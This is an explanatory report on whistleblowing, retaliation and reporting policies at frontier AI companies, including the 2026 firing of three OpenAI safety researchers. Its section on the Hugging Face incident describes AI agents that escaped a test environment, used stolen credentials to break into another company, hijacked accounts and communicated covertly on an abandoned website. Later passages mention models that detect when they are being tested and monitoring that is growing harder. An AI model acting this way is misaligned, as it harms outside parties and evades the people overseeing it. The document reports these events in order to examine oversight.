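The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. According to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it. In his post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, he took the blame and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

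On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were former employees whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them.

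Altman's explanation is hard to assess. Piper's second article included company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. A chief executive may well sign documents without reading every clause, but someone at OpenAI wrote these terms and others presented them to departing employees. The company never cancelled any units, but that offers little reassurance, because it had no reason to carry out the threat if departing employees signed and kept quiet.

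### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner came into conflict with OpenAI's managers while he was still an employee. He worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He gave his account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most valuable research. He showed it to colleagues and a few senior managers, who mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he also sent it to board members. He said this angered the company's leaders and that human resources gave him a formal warning for it.

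OpenAI said it dismissed him for leaking information. By his account, he had sent three outside researchers a document about future safety and security measures for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. The company objected that the document still contained confidential information about its planning. He also said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him he was being fired rather than just warned because of the security memo.

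An OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disagreed with how he described its security.

The leak and the memo could both have played a part. An employer can fairly discipline someone for sending confidential plans to outsiders, but may choose a harsher penalty because that person also embarrassed management. OpenAI's records could show which mattered more, especially if other employees had shared drafts outside the company and kept their jobs. The formal warning is the more troubling part of his story, if he described it accurately. Directors are supposed to supervise the company's managers, and they cannot do that if managers punish people for informing the board.

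### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. The SEC pays rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties. According to Longterm Wiki, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had broken securities law by making employees give up their right to these rewards. They also accused the company of requiring staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, according to *The Washington Post*, which first reported the complaint. An SEC rule forbids agreements that obstruct reports to the agency.

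OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This only partly answered the complaint, which was about confidential reports to the government. The company's reversal in May had freed most former employees to criticise it in public, but an employee could still have believed that she needed permission to talk to a regulator.

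### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, between OpenAI's reversal and the complaint, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

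The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
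4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They attached a condition to the last principle, accepting that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it first. Until then, employees should remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore make public disclosure less likely by setting up a process that its staff trusted.

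The letter's main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Aschenbrenner's memo is a good example. In 2024 no American law set a general security standard for AI models. An employee who reported that spies could easily steal one might therefore not have been reporting illegal activity, unlike an employee who told the SEC that her company had lied to investors.

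Regulating the dangers directly would not remove the need to protect employees who complain about lawful conduct, because legislators need information to regulate. The signatories pointed out that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and weaknesses that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. If the law protects employees only after legislators have identified a danger, it cannot help legislators learn about new ones.

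### Objections and replies

The most common objection from AI companies is that such protections would expose trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used this argument in lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information. William Saunders, one of the signatories, responds in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* (Saunders) by distinguishing trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy the system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or facts about safety measures that give the company no commercial advantage.

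The distinction works well in many cases. An employee can reveal that a company skipped a safety test without explaining how the model works. It is harder to apply when the danger comes from the training method, because the evidence may itself be a trade secret. The letter's third principle explicitly protects trade secrets, but its fourth only discourages releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". A company could reasonably want that exception to be more precise.

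Public warnings can also create security risks. If Aschenbrenner had published a list of weaknesses in OpenAI's defences, he would have helped the spies he was worried about. This is a good reason to limit what people publish, but not to stop them from telling the board or a regulator, who can fix the weakness without announcing it. The signatories largely accepted this, since they wanted employees to use confidential channels first wherever adequate ones existed.

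Another difficulty is that claims of risk can be very vague. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing or could cause harm. That would cover almost any complaint about almost any product, so an employee who had lost an ordinary argument about a launch date could present it as a safety concern. The letter set no standard for how strong the evidence had to be, but a reasonable-belief test would provide one. Forbidding retaliation also does not oblige a company to agree with the employee or delay the launch.

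OpenAI responded to the letter by saying it already had an anonymous hotline. But a hotline run by the company is of limited use to someone concerned about a decision by its leaders. The policy OpenAI published in October 2024 referred concerns about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions, unless the concerns involved alleged misconduct. An employee who thought a launch was dangerous but legal would therefore have had to complain to the people planning it. OpenAI's reporting channels also ran through its legal team, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identifies as a conflict of interest.

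### What companies have published since

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began a campaign to persuade the rest to follow. AIWI's *AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* asks each company to publish at least its full policy, and ideally also figures on how many reports it receives and what happens to the people who make them. Such policies contain procedures and legal guarantees, so a competitor would probably gain little from reading one. The Information nevertheless reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

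Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised it as the first that a major AI company had released without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is generous, because California's law requiring anonymous reporting channels took effect about two weeks later. The policy covers breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks. Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies.

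The channel therefore depends on the commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if risks became too high, and explained why at length. An employee who thinks the company should pause can still say so, but can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach of that commitment.

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks. It covers five of the six companies below but not Microsoft. The institute rated policies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and gave no points where it found no information.

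| | Who may report | Who receives reports | Anonymity | Deadlines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, contractors and others who work for it | Managers, compliance staff or a hotline | Yes, and investigators can ask questions | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | None found |
| Anthropic | Staff, directors and apparently research partners | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Yes, through an outside provider's system | None found | None found |
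| Google DeepMind | Staff, former staff and contractors | Channels in Google's code of conduct | No anonymous two-way channel found | Almost nothing found | Partial |
| Meta | Staff, former staff and contractors | For AI risks, a governance body and two senior AI managers, under a planned procedure | Planned for AI risks | None found | None found |
| Microsoft | Staff | The company's general reporting channels | Yes | None found | None found |
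| xAI | Staff | Not stated | Not stated | None found | None found |

OpenAI revised its policy in January 2026, expanding it from three pages to 13. AIWI found that the company had fully or partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations. The new policy gives AI safety concerns their own category, with examples such as gaps in testing and inadequate safeguards. But it defines the people it covers as those currently working for OpenAI, and mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. Most of the people who signed the Right to Warn letter by name were former employees.

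Google DeepMind has no public whistleblower policy of its own. Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and Google gave the institute further details in the survey. Meta's whistleblower policy is not public. The company told the institute it was developing a procedure for reporting severe AI risks, under which all reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They would understand a technical report, but they may also have made the decision it criticises.

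Microsoft refers staff with concerns about its AI safety framework to its existing reporting channels, with protection from retaliation. The institute mentions Microsoft as one of several large companies that are unusually open about their reporting systems, publishing details such as annual figures on reports. Shane Jones's experience with Microsoft's internal channels shows the limits of this openness.

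xAI has become less explicit. Its earlier framework promised whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, has no such clause. It lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company may learn of an incident, without explaining how an employee should escalate a concern or what protection they would have.

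### How far to trust the policies and their scores

The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 5.7 out of 10 for the quality of its policy, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. In the previous edition, *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Meta scored only 2.2 and the other three leading companies just under 5. Google's place above OpenAI shows how much the scores depend on what companies say about themselves, since outsiders can read OpenAI's policy and find its gaps but must rely on Google's own account for much of its policy.

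Some scores also fit the documents poorly. OpenAI received full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, although its deadlines do not apply to AI safety concerns. It received no points for anonymous two-way communication, which its hotline provides. In the survey, OpenAI chose the answer that it broadly protects people who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, but its explanatory note cited only government agencies, and its policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

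In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. For commitments that encourage staff to speak up, they gave Anthropic 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75% each, and OpenAI 25%. OpenAI lost marks because its framework does not include a promise to protect people from retaliation, although its separate reporting policy does. xAI's high score was for a promise that it has since dropped. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than its framework says.

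Meta received full marks for its list of forbidden forms of retaliation, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Meta's conduct undermined its policy. An AI researcher at Meta who heard about the penalties might reasonably become more cautious, even though Wynn-Williams's book was not mainly a warning about dangerous AI.

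Even a sincere promise may be hard to enforce. Many American employees work "at will", meaning that their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy contains no binding language that gives employees more protection than the law does. The policy was public by January 2026, and later that year OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after an AI hacking incident.

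A policy also achieves little if staff do not know about it or are afraid to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers, and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. A former employee said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on reporting. People who distrust their company are probably more willing to talk to AIWI, so these interviews cannot show how common such fears are.

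Companies could answer many of these doubts by publishing figures. AIWI suggests how many reports a company resolved, how many reporters complained of retaliation, and what share of them later left. A company that receives only three safety reports a year would have to combine several years' figures to avoid exposing anyone. Anthropic has promised to monitor how well its reporting system works, but when AIWI reviewed the policy, the company had not committed to publishing the results.

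## OpenAI in 2026: three safety researchers dismissed after an AI hacking incident

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, about nine months after its revised reporting policy became public. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company.

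### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, where they looked for information they needed for a task.

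OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and gave information to Redwood Research, an AI safety research non-profit. METR published a detailed report in late August, but the reviewers had seen only part of the record. According to a *New York Times* report cited in a letter to Sam Altman from Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI set the terms of the review and supplied data from a single week. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. A review of one week's data could not establish how long such activity had gone on, or who at OpenAI had noticed it.

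### What staff knew and whom they told

The earliest known warning came from two employees who emailed top executives months before the break-in. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

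They had warned about weak monitoring but, as far as the published extracts show, had not predicted an attack on another company. OpenAI has since produced evidence that better monitoring would have helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that OpenAI said on 29 October that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead when tested on a replay of the incident. A replay makes a monitor look better than it is, because its designers already know what to look for. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise on an ordinary day. But 30 hours is a long time in which to stop a test, and the UK AI Security Institute contained its own incident that July within about an hour of noticing it.

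There were other signs before July. OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts at Hugging Face and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026). The researchers who studied the German website suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June and took steps to cut off access. OpenAI's own technical report in August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). An OpenAI staff member told *Time* that the incident felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

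Someone at OpenAI therefore probably knew about related behaviour weeks before the break-in, but it is much less clear whom they told. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Altman when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. The answers would show whether the warnings had reached anyone who could overrule the executives.

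Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* story. The summary also describes independent researchers who found flaws that exposed staff messages, internal code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and who said OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports too. These outsiders had no product to delay, so launch dates cannot fully explain the company's poor response to warnings.

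The two employees had warned OpenAI internally, and the public learned of their emails only because the *Times* obtained them. Representative Greg Casar had already led dozens of members of Congress in a letter of 10 August asking OpenAI about its security, and three weeks later he complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been transparent enough (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). OpenAI's reply of 31 August did not mention the employees' warnings. An internal report can thus stay hidden even from legislators who ask about the danger it describes, unless an employee risks a leak that the company treats as misconduct.

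Ignored emails can also hurt the company later. Gary Marcus, the critic of LaMDA, wrote that if anyone sued OpenAI over its agents, the *Times* headline would be the first exhibit (Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The risk of a lawsuit gives managers a reason to answer written warnings carefully, but it could also tempt them to discourage staff from writing anything down.

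### The Preparedness team

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models and developed ways to reduce them. OpenAI divided the work among existing teams by area, such as cybersecurity and biological risks. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards and that the change would integrate safety more closely with research and model development.

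OpenAI disputed the word "disbanded". A spokesperson said in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that the company still had strong research leaders for each kind of risk, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two descriptions are largely compatible, because in both, specialists work on each risk inside a larger organisation.

Brockman's argument is reasonable, since safety staff who work alongside developers may notice faults sooner and get them fixed more easily. But they may depend on the developers' managers for their pay and promotion. A separate team gives employees somewhere to take concerns that their own managers have dismissed. The reorganisation came within weeks of the disclosure about Hugging Face, when employees had particular reason to want such a team.

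### From the first reports to the letter from Congress

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The article's first version did not name the researchers, but a later version did, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not identify the information or the organisation. The company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

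The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on 8 October with a four-page open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied acting outside their jobs and said they had not told the press about their dismissal. Most of the letter was about their former colleagues, who they worried were now afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

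They also asked OpenAI to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, a promise Altman had repeated on 12 September. They asked it to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. All three had strong views on monitoring. Current models write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak had studied why this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable in OpenAI's Astra models.

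OpenAI responded the next day with an internal memo and a post on X. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

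More specific allegations emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, on the encrypted messaging app Signal were set to delete messages automatically. The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). They said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

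On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They wanted him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. OpenAI had already paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the legislators wanted the pause to last until independent oversight was in place. They gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

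### The two accounts compared

Each researcher has given a different account of what went wrong. Forlini (2026) collected their explanations in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* and asked OpenAI for its own. The company told her about a pattern of violations but gave no specific reason for any of the dismissals.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's position, stated or reported | The researchers' position | Evidence that could settle it |
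|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | The policies were clear, and all three broke them | Policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still changing, and they followed the norms of the time | The policies in force on the relevant dates |
| Korbak's contact with METR | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | OpenAI told him orally that this was the reason | Notes of the dismissal meeting and his instructions for dealing with METR |
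| Balesni's work with other companies | No specific public allegation | Senior people knew about it, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | His messages to managers and the documents he shared |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | Breaches of rules on "accessing" sensitive information | She had permission, then asked IT to remove the access, and opened one sensitive email by accident | IT requests, email logs and the executive's account |
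| The Signal chats | The messages were set to disappear, and it suspected a leak of model designs | They shared no confidential information | Surviving messages and Greenblatt's account |
| A press article about Astra's design | No public accusation that they were the source | They were not the source, and the article harmed their work | The journalists' sources, which they would normally protect |

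Wang's explanation should be the easiest to check. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and its messages appeared among her own without any sign of whom they were meant for. She says that after opening the sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If she is right, there should be at least two requests to IT, one from before she opened the email and one from soon after. The email system's logs may also show how many of the executive's messages she opened, and a number as high as 50 would not fit her account.

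Korbak's case depends on what he was allowed to tell METR. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation and says that talking to METR was his job, but he may still have told it more than he should have. If OpenAI had withheld some records from METR, he would have exceeded his role by sharing them. But the researchers claim that OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation. If so, even a careful employee could have broken a rule without knowing it existed.

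The allegation against Balesni resembles OpenAI's dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner two years earlier. Both men said they had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders. An employee can judge fairly well whether a document contains a password or a customer's name, but much less easily whether a general description of a model would help a competitor. The company could have avoided some of this uncertainty by having a second person approve such documents before employees shared them. Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout, and their replies would be strong evidence for him if they survive.

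The disappearing messages are weaker evidence of leaking than they first appear, because a security-conscious researcher worried about a stolen phone might also want messages deleted. The setting helps distinguish the two only if leakers use it much more often. It also leaves both sides without a record that might have settled the question. Redwood took part in the review, and OpenAI had itself given the organisation information about the incident, so some contact between OpenAI's staff and Redwood may have been legitimate. This would not have entitled anyone to discuss the design of an unrelated model.

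The researchers also mentioned rumours that they had shared a board-level memo. They said OpenAI never raised this allegation with them, so they had no chance to respond. An investigation is more likely to be wrong if the people it accuses don't hear all the allegations. OpenAI called its investigation thorough, but at the end of October members of Congress were still asking what the three had shared and with whom.

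### The safety executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had already faced a similar accusation that year. In January it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned adult mode that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to a summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s report by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station.

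The stated reason for the executive's dismissal had nothing to do with adult mode, so an investigator could examine it separately. The investigator would want to know what the colleague alleged, when he complained, whether anyone else witnessed the conduct, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives for similar behaviour. Retaliation would be a less likely explanation if he complained before the executive objected to adult mode, and a more likely one if managers went looking for complaints after she objected. The dates alone would not prove either account, because a colleague may have good reasons to complain late.

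OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to keep the details private, because publishing them could identify the colleague and discourage others from reporting discrimination. Executives who oppose a product should still have to answer such complaints, but a company should not be able to use a complaint to get rid of a critic. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did so in this case.

KFGO also reported on an OpenAI researcher who resigned over plans for advertising in ChatGPT because she feared the ads could manipulate users. She explained her reasons in an essay for *The New York Times*. Because she resigned, she could choose when and how to explain her departure, while the dismissed executive had to answer an accusation before people would consider her objections to the product.

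### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A person who claims retaliation generally has to show that she reported something, that her employer knew about it, and that it punished her because of the report, though the exact test depends on the law. The January executive had made an identifiable objection. The October researchers say they were mostly doing their assigned work with outside groups, which helps to explain their conduct but makes it harder to identify the report for which OpenAI supposedly punished them. Balesni gave a broader explanation. According to Chan, he wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

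Korbak had at least discussed one sensitive subject in public. On 9 September Blumenthal's letter cited one of Korbak's posts on X to support the point that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later. That timing would interest an investigator, but it could also have an innocent explanation. The dismissals came shortly after police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room and the press published leaked details of Astra's design. After such incidents, a company might enforce its rules more strictly against everyone.

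As in Aschenbrenner's case, both motives may have been present. It helps to ask whether the company would have dismissed the same person for the same breach if she had never caused trouble. The best evidence is usually how it treated other people. If OpenAI had only warned a salesperson who used disappearing messages to discuss confidential plans with a customer, dismissing a safety researcher for the same thing would look suspicious. If it had dismissed the salesperson too, the researcher's claim would be much weaker. This comparison requires personnel files that OpenAI has and the dismissed employees don't.

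The reasons an employer gives are also evidence, especially if they change. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason only orally. BART likewise gave no written reasons when it dismissed its engineers in 1972. A written explanation would have committed OpenAI to one account that Korbak could challenge. The later reports about Signal do not prove that OpenAI changed its explanation, because it may have had several reasons from the beginning. But without a written record, nobody outside the company can tell which reasons it had at the time and which it added later.

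Secrecy makes it hard for either side to prove its case in public. OpenAI cannot publish a leaked model design to prove that someone leaked it, and the researchers would risk another breach of confidentiality by publishing their work messages to clear themselves. A court can sometimes examine such evidence in private, and the two sides could also agree on an independent investigator with access to all of it. The company would have to let the investigator publish her conclusions for them to be useful, though the evidence could remain secret.

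Safety work makes accidental breaches more likely, because it often involves discussing confidential systems with outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that each message to an outside evaluator has an independent 1 in 500 chance of containing something a strict reader would consider sensitive. An employee who sends five messages has about a 1% chance of committing a breach, while an equally careful employee who sends 500 has about a 63% chance. An investigator who searches the second employee's phone will therefore probably find a violation, whatever the reason for the search. To judge whether the company was retaliating, one would also need to know why it searched her phone and whether it searched the phones of people who had not raised concerns.

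A company can reduce this problem before a dispute arises by listing what an outside evaluator may see, providing a channel that saves messages, and naming someone who can quickly answer questions about borderline cases. It can also treat a small breach that an employee reports herself differently from one she conceals. Clear rules would protect the company too, since an employee who ignored them could no longer say that she had been doing her job as she understood it.

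### Whether the dismissals silenced other staff

People sometimes stop saying things they are allowed to say because they fear punishment, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This can happen without a ban. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three researchers, the dismissals may have frightened other employees who could not tell what the three had done wrong. An employee who had exchanged similar messages with METR would have had good reason to stop until she knew what was allowed.

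The researchers say this is already happening. Korbak described how a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". They may well have heard from frightened colleagues. But they were also defending themselves in a public dispute, and people who still feel comfortable speaking up have less reason to contact a dismissed colleague. Warnings like Wang's may also add to the fear, whether or not they are accurate.

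Comparing what staff did before and after 1 October would give better evidence. OpenAI could measure how many safety concerns staff raised, what share were anonymous, and how often employees contacted approved outside evaluators. A fall in reports could be due to chance, though. If a company normally receives ten reports a quarter, and they are independent and arrive at a steady rate, it will receive six or fewer in about 13% of quarters and three or fewer in about 1%. Even a fall too large to be likely by chance might have happened because the company had paused the tests that usually produced concerns, as OpenAI did that autumn.

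A rise in reports would not rule out fear either, because employees who no longer felt safe talking to a manager might use the anonymous hotline instead. Employees could say in an anonymous survey whether they had kept a concern to themselves, and why. The survey would be most useful if an outside organisation ran it and asked staff at other AI companies the same questions, since the summer's incidents could have made people across the industry more cautious.

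OpenAI's staff had been willing to speak up before the dismissals. According to the researchers' letter, 394 employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, which popularised Wang's term "pacing". If a similar petition now attracted only 50 signatures, fear would be one plausible explanation, though some of the original signatories might have left or changed their minds. Some employees at AI companies still spoke up. In November, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about the dangers of unreleased models. If fear of dismissal discourages employees from talking to their managers or approved evaluators, some may go to journalists instead, the outcome a company worried about leaks should least want.

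## Warnings taken to Congress and the press in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two former employees publicly criticised their companies under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X and testified to New York City's legislators four weeks later. David Robinson, who had led the team writing the safety reports that OpenAI publishes when it launches a model, resigned and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. Both warned mainly about how their companies work, which is harder for an official to investigate than a fault in one system.

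### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text. He had done this for three years, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, when he resigned on 8 September. In his first post, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build AI that could improve itself. By 13 September his seven posts had 169 million views, according to a personal blog, paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

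He left Anthropic after only four months with no vested shares, because staff there must stay for six months before any vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which called him an "Anthropic whistleblower". He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to the suspicion that insiders' alarming stories are advertising. It is less complete for OpenAI, because he still had shares in that company, though he had accused it just as strongly.

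Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in its oversight. He added that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. His honesty about what he had not seen makes him more believable, but his account gave officials no incident to investigate or decision to reverse.

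In the published interview, he doesn't mention raising these concerns with managers first. If he didn't raise them internally, critics could fairly say he gave Anthropic no chance to respond. But an internal report might have achieved little, since senior people at the company already agreed with much of what he said.

### How Anthropic answered

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to paddo, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and also published a plan to keep building. Within days Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down, though a coordinated slowdown faced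 several obstacles (*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, an Associated Press report published by WGAU, 2026).

Anthropic's staff mostly accepted the danger, and whistleblowers seldom get that much agreement. AECL, by contrast, told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and Google called Lemoine's claims wholly unfounded. The remaining dispute at Anthropic was about whether to continue, which an internal investigation cannot settle because there is no missing fact to find. Coxon thought that fear of rivals made it too easy to justify going on, and described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

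Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI before Anthropic sold its shares to the public, according to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026). Coxon had no Anthropic shares to sell, but if Amodei had a commercial reason to sound alarmed, his agreement with Coxon is weaker evidence that Coxon was right. A commercial motive is a less likely explanation for Hubinger's admission, since a company gains little by telling customers that it has no plan.

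### The hearings in Washington and New York

Coxon's posts caused alarm in Congress. One House Democrat told Axios that legislators should "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support one bill. Coxon testified on 5 October to the New York City Council, not to Congress.

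Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to automate AI research. He gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. He says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that people would then be like the directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would rely on AI-generated explanations of what was happening. Human directors already depend heavily on what managers tell them, so this would worsen an existing weakness.

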